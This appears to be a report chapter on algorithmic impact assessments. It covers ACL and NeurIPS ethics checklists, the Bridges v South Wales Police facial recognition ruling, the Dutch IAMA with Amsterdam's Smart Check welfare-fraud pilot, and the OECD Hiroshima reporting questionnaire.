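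Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, gave feedback from a language model to reviewers instead of authors. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback in a randomised experiment updated their reviews. NeurIPS has also had to deal with papers written by AI. In 2026 its position paper track decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, under its policy on AI use (NeurIPS, 2026).

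A newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, also had trouble with the checklist. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had it answer the questions for about 80 papers. On social impact, it matched human annotators about 65% of the time, and it often answered no because the paper had no section with that title. The annotators also agreed with one another less on subjective questions. But the model's worst result was on licences, at 47%, so a factual question isn't always easy to check.

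### Whether factual questions improved reporting

A defender of these checklists could argue that the other questions are worth having even if the one on risks often fails. Researchers know which licence their data has, how much computing power they used and what they paid their annotators. They may forget to report these details, and a checklist can remind them, as the surgical checklist reminded teams about antibiotics.

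The best evidence on how checklists affect reporting comes from an earlier NLP checklist, which covered only reproducibility. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, which other researchers had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced, including information on computational efficiency and summary statistics.

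The comparison is biased in the checklist's favour, because the later figures are based on what authors claimed and the earlier ones on what somebody found. Authors do overclaim: 38.8% of submissions to NeurIPS in 2019 claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 27.7%. If NLP authors overclaimed at the same rate, about 33% would have provided a link to code, rather than the 46% who reported one.

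Some authors clearly weren't reading the questions, since more than 600 submissions had a yes for every item. Conferences accepted these less often than average. After the initial rise, reporting also changed little across the four conferences. The evidence for the defence is therefore decent but not strong. The checklist probably improved reporting on experiments, by an unknown amount, and then had little further effect.

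There is no such evidence for licences or annotators' pay, because the earlier checklist didn't cover either. At EMNLP 2025, the part that includes licences had one of the higher shares of yes answers, but there are no figures from before the checklist to show whether that was an improvement. The figures for the part on annotators were low, but they include papers that had no annotators or participants, so they don't show a failure. Jinnath and Zhao have released their data, so somebody could count how many of the papers that used annotators or participants reported pay.

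About 47% of main-track authors answered yes to A2, the question on risks. That could be a large improvement if hardly any papers discussed risks before the checklist, but someone would have to read a sample of papers from before and after its introduction to find out.

B4 also did badly, even though whether a team searched its data for people's names is a matter of fact, not judgement. This may be because answering yes requires more work. A team can report the computing it used in one line, because it has already done the experiment. Checking a dataset for personal information could take days, and the deadline may be hours away by the time authors fill in the checklist. ACL encourages authors to look at the questions early in a project for this reason. Moving B4 to the start of a project would probably help the people in the data more than rewording it.

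## The South Wales Police facial recognition assessment in court

ACL doesn't have enough reviewers to look closely at every paper's answers on ethics. By contrast, in June 2020, three Court of Appeal judges in London had three days to consider South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, including two forms the force had filled in about it. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had sued the force with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

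### Scanning faces in Cardiff

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores its similarity to each face on the list. If a score is above a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the person. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer people on the list but produces more false alerts.

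South Wales Police began its facial recognition trial in May 2017, using NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Over about 50 deployments, the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people the police had no interest in. It immediately deleted the measurements of any face that didn't match.

Bridges complained about two deployments. On 21 December 2017, police parked a van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and used watchlists of 919 people, including every crime suspect in the force's area. The software produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, cameras covered the entrance to an arms fair where Bridges was protesting. The software correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's fair, and police took no further action.

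### The two forms

The force completed an equality impact assessment in April 2017, just before the trial. The assessment considered whether the system might affect people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex. According to *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (Squires, Wills and Goulding, 2020), the written case by Bridges's lawyers, the force completed the DPIA in October 2018, after both deployments. An earlier privacy impact assessment was dated February 2018.

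The High Court accepted both forms in 2019. Its judgment, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, explains how closely a court should examine a DPIA. A reasonable attempt to comply with the law isn't enough. A court should reject an assessment that rests on something "demonstrably false" or is clearly lacking, but it shouldn't second-guess a conscientious one. This limit is sensible because judges aren't experts in every system that comes before them, but it means someone who merely disagrees with an organisation's judgement of a risk will usually lose.

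### Who could be on the list, and where

Bridges's first argument was that the scanning breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with this right must be "in accordance with the law", which partly means that the rules must be clear enough to stop officials from using their powers arbitrarily. The Court of Appeal decided that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to choose who went on a watchlist and where to put the cameras.

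When the judges asked what limits there were on the system's use, the force's barrister referred them partly to the forms. The privacy impact assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. The DPIA left that category out, even though the force had put such people on its watchlists. The police wrote in the DPIA that they had used the system at every type of event, from music and sports to indoor arenas, but they set no limit on where they could use it in future.

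Bridges won on this ground and, as a result, on his third ground, which concerned the DPIA. The police had assumed in the DPIA that their use of the system would comply with Article 8. Because it didn't, the court held that they had failed to properly assess the risks to people's rights or to set out measures to deal with them, both of which the law requires.

The court rejected some harsher criticisms of the DPIA. The police had acknowledged that people might find the technology intrusive, and had explained that they intended to scan as many faces as possible. Several other complaints fell outside the ground of appeal, so the judges didn't rule on them. These included complaints that the DPIA left out racial and gender bias, the consequences of a false match, and the effect on freedom of expression and assembly. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how much a DPIA must contain on those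 subjects.

The DPIA's main mistake was a legal one, which two High Court judges had also made after hearing three days of argument. It seems harsh to expect a police employee filling in a form to have done better. But the underlying gap was easier to spot: there was no rule on who could not go on a watchlist, and anyone who had asked for one would have found that out.

### The grounds that failed

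Bridges's second ground was that the scanning was disproportionate. Squires and colleagues calculated that an average deployment scanned about 12,000 faces, correctly identified 2.35 people and led to 0.88 arrests, generally for fairly minor offences. They wanted the court to weigh those results against the effect on everyone scanned. The judges replied that the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that many negligible effects don't add up to a serious one through "simple multiplication".

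The judges accepted that a court might consider everyone affected when somebody challenges a general policy, but Bridges had complained about what happened to him on two occasions. Someone deciding whether to use a system should still consider how many people it will affect, because a small chance of a wrongful stop matters more when half a million people face it.

The fourth ground concerned a separate document in which police must set out how they will comply with data protection law when they process sensitive data. The High Court had doubted whether the force's version was detailed enough but declined to decide, which the Court of Appeal thought was reasonable. Both deployments took place before the relevant law came into force, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, considered the document just about adequate. The force later revised it using new guidance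 from the Commissioner.

### What the police hadn't found out

The fifth ground, the most useful for anyone designing a form, concerned section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This public sector equality duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. An authority must consider the effects of a policy before adopting it and keep considering them afterwards. It must also take reasonable steps to get any information it needs to do so. The judges repeated a principle from earlier cases that the duty is "not a question of ticking boxes".

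According to Squires and colleagues, the equality form contained the right question, whether the system "could have a differential impact" by race or sex. The police answered that it couldn't, because the software does not define a person's race or sex, and decided they didn't need a full assessment.

This answer deals only with direct discrimination, such as setting the software to look for black people. Indirect discrimination can occur when an organisation applies the same rule to everyone but the rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Software that never records anyone's race can still mistake black people for suspects more often than it does white people.

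At the hearing, Bridges's barrister concentrated on the force's continuing failure to investigate possible bias in the software, so the court did not need to decide whether the 2017 form was unlawful. It held that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. The judges accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this product, but Bridges didn't need any, because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority look for bias.

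The police relied partly on the fact that an officer checked each alert. Canada's immigration department gave a similar reason for rating its passport system as low-impact. The judges thought a human check didn't meet the duty, since people also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone they have never seen.

A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had also reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that he saw no bias.

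| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlisted people with unusually generic faces. Edgell also found that 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones were for people he classed as "white north European".

These figures can't show whether the software was biased, because Edgell didn't know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. Suppose 10,000 white shoppers and 100 black shoppers pass a camera, and the software wrongly flags ten white shoppers and one black shopper. About 91% of the false alerts are for white people, but a black shopper is ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A higher share of the alerts for women were false, but that doesn't prove bias either, since it could mean that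 fewer wanted women walked past.

The police couldn't get the missing numbers from their own deployments because the system deleted the data of everyone who didn't match. This was an important privacy protection, but it meant the force needed a separate test, for example with volunteers whose race and sex the testers had recorded.

### The supplier's training data

Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave expert evidence for Bridges, explained that facial recognition software can be less accurate for groups poorly represented in its training data. NEC's head of facial recognition, Paul Roberts, replied that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. But he would not disclose its exact makeup or sources, which he said were commercially sensitive. Jain said he couldn't tell from this whether the software was biased.

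The judges didn't decide between them. They thought the company's secrecy might be understandable, but that the police couldn't use it as an excuse, because an authority can't delegate its equality duty to a supplier. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. Squires and colleagues add that the force does not appear to have secured a contractual right to see the data, even in confidence.

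Jain thought a proper check required the training data. Testing the finished software seems more useful, because balanced training data doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and a supplier can allow a test without sharing its data. A British welfare office that bought a fraud model would owe the same duty to its claimants, so it should get the right to test the model before signing the contract.

### Better questions for the same forms

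The table compares what the police wrote with what the court required. The last column suggests what a specialist might have asked.

| Subject | What the police wrote | What the court required | What a specialist might have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | It could include people "where intelligence is required" | Clear limits on officers' choice | Privacy lawyer: Who can't you put on the list? |
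| Location | They had used the system at all types of event | Criteria for choosing a place | Privacy lawyer: Why do you expect to find someone on the list there? |
| Race and sex | The software doesn't define either | Reasonable steps to find out about bias | Discrimination lawyer: Could the same process wrongly flag one group more often? Software tester: What is the false alert rate for each group at the threshold you will use? |

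A form could include every question in the last column, and the first two would probably have exposed the problem without an expert's help. The questions on bias would have made it harder to give the answer about not defining race. But the police would still have needed someone to run the test and someone to recognize that Edgell's percentages didn't answer the question.

### The limits of a lawsuit

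The Court of Appeal could demand documents, hear from experts and reject a completed form. Few internal reviewers can do this. But the court did not rule until August 2020, more than three years after the police began their trial, and by then they had scanned hundreds of thousands of people. Bridges and the police agreed that the only remedy he needed was a declaration that the force had broken the law.

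A court can also review an assessment only if somebody sues. Most people whose faces the system scanned had no reason to think that anything had happened to them. The police couldn't confirm from their records that they had scanned Bridges, but accepted for practical reasons that they had. Bridges had Liberty's support, and neither side sought its legal costs from the other. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, the courts didn't consider AI in public decision-making again for more than five years.

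One ruling can still improve many other assessments. In *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020), the law firm Gowling WLG advised organisations considering facial recognition to assume in their DPIAs that the technology would probably infringe people's privacy. This is a better starting point than the one South Wales Police used, though organisations could easily copy this assumption into their forms without investigating further.

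South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police now have a longer set of documents for retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images after an event. Gwent Police's *Policy document for the use of RFR* lists a DPIA, an equality impact assessment, operating procedures and training materials. The force's *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018* includes a yes-or-no form. One question is whether the force carries out DPIAs, and the answer is "Y", with a reference number. The number helps an auditor find the DPIA, but someone still has to read the assessment itself.

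The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can do this without waiting for a lawsuit. Its *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) explains that the ICO can carry out compulsory audits as well as ones an organisation agrees to.

### Facial recognition in 2026

The next major case concerned London's Metropolitan Police. In February 2024, its system matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Police officers can also confuse brothers who look alike, so a human check may easily miss this kind of mistake.

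Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's 2024 policy and lost. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy contains the limits missing in South Wales. The policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets detailed criteria for watchlists.

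Officers must also assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it could discourage lawful protest. The judges considered this a real safeguard. But the claim was about the policy, so they didn't have to decide whether officers had completed any of these assessments well.

Thompson and Carlo also did not bring a claim under the equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the judges called the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Both claimants said they wanted to challenge the ruling, according to LBC.

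Police use of the technology has grown. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year, but without a comparison area it's unclear how much of this was due to the cameras. Privacy International (2026) reports that in November 2026 the force began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' mobile devices. Because officers carry these devices with them, the trial again raises the question of where they can use facial recognition.

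The Home Office also announced that the software in its live facial recognition vans had undergone independent testing, and that its own tests of a new algorithm for retrospective searches had found it highly accurate and unbiased. South Wales Police had failed to do this kind of work. But the announcement doesn't include error rates for different groups or the thresholds used. A police force would need both, because a result at one threshold may not hold at another.

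The government plans to require that any technology police use be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would also monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction to stop them using a technology. It could therefore act without a member of the public having to sue, and possibly before a system had harmed anyone.

These plans are not yet law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes them in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and specialist staff. He had recently observed several live deployments and found that practice still differed between police forces.

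## Dutch rights discussions and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or IAMA), colleagues with different jobs discuss each question and agree on an answer. The assessment is designed to include people such as discrimination lawyers, one of whom might have stopped South Wales Police from answering that its software couldn't discriminate because it didn't record race.

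Utrecht University developed the IAMA for the Interior Ministry in 2021. The Netherlands had good reason to want such an assessment. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, says that an algorithm played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal that led the government to resign. The authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Lighthouse Reports also found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients based on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch.

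According to a Dutch Senate paper (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the central government agreed in 2022 to assess how new high-risk AI systems would affect human rights, using the IAMA or a comparable tool. Other public bodies are responsible for their own assessments.

### How the discussion works

Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) announced the second version of the IAMA in February 2026. The new version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends that a group of four to seven people meet in person, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The accompanying guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), adds that the moderator should have no stake in the project and that at least two people should understand the technology, so that the group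 doesn't have to rely on one person's judgment. Somebody types each answer on a shared screen, and the group approves it before moving on.

The first three parts cover why the organisation wants the algorithm, what the algorithm is, and how staff will use it. The group describes the problem and the goal, finds the legal basis, and discusses the data, the likely errors and any bias. It then considers what staff do with the output, who is affected, and whether those people have a say or can opt out.

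One useful question is what undesirable outcomes an error could lead to. The guide's list of participants includes someone who knows the field where the algorithm will be used, so a caseworker from the welfare office could correct the data scientist's answer before it was recorded.

The fourth part is about rights and has several steps:

1. The group lists the rights that the algorithm could harm or protect, then keeps only those it would realistically affect. Equal treatment, data protection and fair procedure nearly always apply, and the guide suggests adding one or two others.
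2. A lawyer looks for laws and court rulings that already cover these rights. If they settle whether the interference is justified, the group skips the next three steps.
3. The group judges how serious the interference is, based on how important the threatened aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm would restrict it. The result is light, medium or serious.
4. The group considers whether the algorithm will achieve its goal, and whether that justifies an interference this serious.
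5. The group looks for less harmful alternatives, including ones without an algorithm, and for ways to improve the design.

If the group decides at step 4 or 5 that using the algorithm would be unreasonable, it has to stop and rethink its plan. Otherwise, it weighs the interests the algorithm serves against those it harms and writes advice on whether to use it. A senior official or politician makes the decision and has to explicitly accept or reject any remaining risks.

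The Dutch assessment produces no total score, unlike Canada's. Gerards and colleagues concede that weighing things like cost savings against privacy can never be fully rational, because they are so hard to compare.

### Fifteen assessments in 2023

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the first version, which the ministry funded. Staff from Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, guided 15 assessments. Municipalities supplied eight of the algorithms and provinces supplied two. The other participants included the tax authority, the military police and the education inspectorate.

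The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days. Between three and 20 people attended each session. In the biggest groups, a few people did most of the talking, and one participant didn't understand why they had been told to come. Some of the smallest groups had nobody to raise critical questions. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight people. With six, the discussion would take 30 hours of staff time, not counting any legal research.

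The discussions had benefits that a person filling in a form alone does not get. Participants who had doubted that the exercise would be useful were always pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing why colleagues in other roles had made certain decisions, and the organisations understood their algorithms better when an outside developer took part. The moderators felt free to ask basic questions about things everyone else took for granted.

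Some discussions also exposed ethical problems serious enough that the group had to take the project back to the people responsible, even though it didn't infringe any fundamental right. This is the best evidence that the discussions made a difference, but Straatman and colleagues don't say how many cases there were or whether anyone changed or abandoned an algorithm. Utrecht's staff normally had no access to the completed documents, so the findings are mostly participants' opinions and moderators' observations.

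Participants wanted a shorter form, less overlap with the DPIA, and a quick scan to show whether an algorithm needed a full assessment. Many couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. The moderators from the Rijks ICT Gilde thought the questions often stayed superficial. They also thought the group sometimes had time to discuss data quality only in the abstract, when somebody needed to examine the data. Some organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add. The participants were mainly officials, advisers and suppliers, though at least one citizen attended a session.

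One reason to discount the enthusiasm is that Utrecht University designed the IAMA and also supervised eight of the 15 assessments. All the organisations were volunteers, and the ministry struggled to find enough of them. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to be included. Almost all the algorithms had also already been developed, which made them harder to change.

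Nobody compared these discussions with a form filled in by one person. A simple test would be to have the project leader answer the questions alone before the group discusses them, then count the harms that only the group found.

### What the groups wrote down

For a second evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), from a consultancy that the ministry hired, read ten completed IAMAs from five public bodies, all on the first version of the form. They judged whether each of the 570 answers addressed the question and gave reasons, but they couldn't judge whether the answers were true.

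| Part | Questions | Complete | Adequate | Incomplete | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| What | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| How | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten documents were good. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Several groups wrote only "very open" when asked how open the organisation could be about the algorithm. Groups often answered questions about bias by discussing data quality, as if good data couldn't be biased. Three documents didn't make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge later whether it was necessary.

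Groups also tended to answer from the organisation's point of view, even when asked about effects on citizens. Four of the ten gave incomplete answers to those questions. In interviews, the organisations said a mixed team worked fairly well for the earlier parts but was less useful for the part on rights. People soon reverted to their own interests or position, and sometimes moved quickly to discussing the rights the algorithm would benefit.

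Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Discussion can't make up for knowledge that all the participants lack. Several organisations had a moderator, but this didn't reliably lead to a better document, since moderators mostly kept the discussion on track.

The privacy assessments from these organisations were much more consistent, ranging from reasonable to excellent. Staff knew data protection law better, and regulators publish guidance on it. This suggests that ordinary officials can learn to complete forms well if they have practice and guidance, which is a good argument for using forms. Blijden and colleagues recommend writing similar guidance and sample answers for human rights.

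They also warn against judging an IAMA only by its paperwork. All the organisations said the IAMA had started an ethical discussion, which they had previously had much less or not at all. That discussion is valuable even if the document is poor, but a citizen challenging the algorithm, or a court, can't examine it unless it is written down.

This was another small, self-selected group. The ministry invited dozens of organisations and only five sent documents, so the average IAMA may be worse than these ten.

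### Rights and probability

Mantelero raised a related objection to the first version. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the IAMA focuses on the user's needs and the product's features, and doesn't adequately assess the rights at stake. The trial supports this objection. Only seven of the form's 57 questions were in the part on rights, and the standard schedule gave that part one hour out of five, so a group could spend four hours on the design before properly discussing any rights.

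The second version is better in this respect. The part on rights now has 16 of the 68 numbered questions, not counting the conclusion. The group starts listing rights in the second session, which gives the lawyer time to do research before the last session. Counting questions is a crude measure, though, especially because groups can skip many of the new ones if the law already answers them.

Mantelero also thinks an assessment should estimate the severity and likelihood of harm for each right, as his own method does. The IAMA's rating of seriousness leaves out likelihood. Suppose one algorithm wrongly stops one benefit payment in ten, and another wrongly stops one in a million. A group could rate both as "serious", because the right at stake is equally important and each affected claimant loses the same amount.

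*Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, from Utrecht's Data School, includes the likelihood of an infringement among its questions. In the new version, the group doing the assessment also drops rights that the algorithm wouldn't realistically affect. That removes far-fetched risks but doesn't separate common harms from rare ones. In the conclusion, the group has to consider how likely the benefits are, but there is no question about how likely the harms are. Adding one would be easy. Without it, a group could discount an uncertain benefit but count an unlikely harm in full, or ignore the harm because nobody had estimated how likely it was.

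### Smart Check

Amsterdam did an IAMA on a system much like the welfare office's. From April to July 2023, the city tested a model called Smart Check on real applications for welfare benefits. The city describes the model in the national Algorithm Register, in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating".

Smart Check labelled every application as worth investigating or not. It used 15 data points, including information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city trained it on past applications to find patterns associated with those that had "required further investigation".

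The description doesn't specify whether an application counted as requiring investigation because staff had decided to investigate it or because they had found something wrong. The difference matters because in the first case, the model would learn to copy the staff's decisions, including any prejudices behind them. The child-abuse tool in Allegheny County has a similar problem.

When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it was worth investigating. If it was, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. They could also refer an application for investigation when the model hadn't flagged it.

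Amsterdam had sensible reasons for trying the model. Investigations are unpleasant for applicants who have done nothing wrong, and the city hoped that choosing cases better would mean fewer investigations. It also wanted to stop people from receiving money they weren't entitled to and getting into debt as a result.

The register lists an IAMA, a DPIA and an ethical guide. The city also mentions a separate AI impact assessment, a quick scan for information security, and an audit framework for algorithms. Few of the other systems in this report went through so many assessments. But only the DPIA has a link, so readers of the register can't see how the group answered the IAMA's questions about rights.

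### Bias before and during the pilot

In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project. MIT Technology Review's article was *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), the model gave biased results in testing and the city revised it. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

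Mark's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's newsletter, reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. It also says the city had tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means giving some past cases more influence than others. The newsletter is a weaker source than the investigation, and the Fund's summary confirms only the bias against women.

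A reversal like this is quite possible. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, all entitled to benefits, the model might wrongly flag 100 men and 50 women. The city then reweights the data until the model flags 75 of each. That balance holds for the old applications, but new applicants may have different incomes or housing, and the same model might flag 60 men and 90 women. The difference could also be partly chance if the pilot is small.

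Amsterdam doesn't list sex or nationality among the data for Smart Check, but housing and income can act as proxies for them. The city tested for this kind of bias, which South Wales Police had overlooked.

The city found in the pilot that Smart Check was still not "fair and effective", according to MIT Technology Review's article on the Pulitzer Center's website. A model that puts some groups at a disadvantage is even harder to defend if it is also ineffective.

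The register's entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, gives a very different impression. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, but has no figures for either claim. It marks the system as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but doesn't mention what the pilot found.

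Someone who read only this entry would think the model was successful and wouldn't know why Amsterdam gave it up. A required field for pilot results would fix this, and the city already has that information.

### An objection to suspicion itself

The council that represents Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected to treating them as suspects, rather than to the model's error rates, so no bias test could answer its objection.

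Smart Check screened every application. If someone who had just lost her job asked the city for help, software would assess whether to investigate her, even if everything on her form was true. If that is degrading, it degrades the people the model clears as well as those it flags, and it would still do so if the model made no mistakes and treated every group equally.

This objection could be raised at several points in the IAMA. The first version already covered public values, effects on citizens and alternatives to the algorithm. In the second, the group also considers unwanted effects on society, such as the erosion of trust in public institutions. Another question is whether anyone has concerns that the group hasn't discussed enough. The guide also tells groups to include problems that existed before the algorithm, so nobody could leave out the suspicion on the grounds that staff had always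 investigated some applicants.

So the assessment needed someone to raise the objection and someone with the power to act on it, not another question on the form. Outside groups can take part in an IAMA or contribute separately, but their presence isn't required. A group of only officials might write "some applicants may find this unpleasant", which is true but much weaker than what the council meant.

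Even an accurate record might not fully represent the objection. In the conclusion of an IAMA, suspicion would become one interest to weigh against others, such as saving public money. But people who reject a system on principle don't think a large enough saving would make it acceptable.

The wording of the goal can also determine early on which alternatives the city takes seriously. If the goal is to find more unlawful applications with the same number of staff, trusting applicants will look like a poor alternative. If the goal is to pay the right people the right amount, the city might consider helping applicants fill in the form, since staff sometimes have to investigate only because information is missing or unclear. The group writes down the goal in the first part of the IAMA, so welfare recipients would need to be involved by then to influence it.

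The objection also has a weakness, which is that Amsterdam investigated applicants before Smart Check and continued after the experiment ended. An applicant investigated on an official's hunch is no better off than one flagged by a model, and may be worse off if the official is more biased than the model. A model that worked could have spared some honest people an investigation. Opponents could reply that software makes it easy to screen everyone, and that a city with a fair model would have less reason to question whether it needs so many checks. Both arguments are reasonable, and measuring the model's accuracy more precisely wouldn't settle the disagreement.

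An IAMA can, in principle, end with advice not to use the algorithm. Blijden and colleagues included a question in their interviews about whether an organisation had ever reached that conclusion, but they don't report the answers. The answers would be useful because an assessment that never leads to such advice gives people who object to a system little reason to take part.

### A failure that the city noticed

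There is a good case that the process worked. Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias, tried to correct the bias, ran a pilot for a few months, tested again and stopped the project. South Wales Police, by contrast, had never checked its software for bias. Amsterdam stopped even though it had spent a lot of time and money on Smart Check, which usually makes failure harder to admit.

In response to a public records request, the city also gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. This is far more than outsiders usually get. The journalists could examine the model itself, whereas critics of Canada's visa system had to rely on a form and posts on Reddit.

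It is less clear how much the forms helped. After completing the assessments, the city discovered the remaining bias by measuring what the model did with new applications. The IAMA may have helped by making the city plan how to monitor the model and decide what would count as success, but the city might have done this anyway, given what had happened in Rotterdam and in the childcare scandal.

The pilot also put real applicants at risk of an unfair investigation. The city could have run the model on new applications for a few months without showing staff the labels, then compared the labels with what staff found. This wouldn't have caught every mistake, since staff wouldn't have investigated everyone the model flagged. But before any label affected an applicant, it could have shown whether the model flagged women more often than men.

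## The OECD questionnaire for developers of advanced AI

Amsterdam's officials knew that Smart Check would screen people applying for welfare in the city, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know whom the model will affect. A welfare office might use it to summarise claimants' letters, a school to mark essays and a bank to write software. The developer has to assess the model before most of these customers have decided how to use it.

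A developer can test its model for risks that depend little on the customer, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons or how often it invents facts. But the developer can't learn from its own tests that one welfare office stops payments the day an inspection opens. The students who assessed an imaginary chatbot had the same difficulty when their version had no fixed purpose.

The questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, is about the company rather than a particular product. Developers describe how they look for risks in general, and don't have to list the risks of any one model. This avoids a problem with product forms, on which companies list the intended uses, because such a list doesn't help much when there could be thousands of uses.

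### Thirty-nine questions

The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. They agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025 to monitor whether companies follow the code. The examples below are shortened from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

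| Section | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you define and classify risks? |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How do test results inform what you do about risks? |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Do you publish reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Do you report information about incidents publicly? |
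| Labelling AI content | 2 | How can users tell that they are interacting with AI? |
| Safety research | 4 | What research are you pursuing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support training in digital skills? |

Only one question, on whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, is yes-or-no. The rest have open text boxes with no length limit.

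The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, or about five or six minutes per question. That gives a company enough time to describe its existing policies, but not to investigate anything.

Taking part is voluntary, but according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company that does so has to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and complete the form again at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the company is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they don't verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that is "not in line with its submission".

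### Who answered

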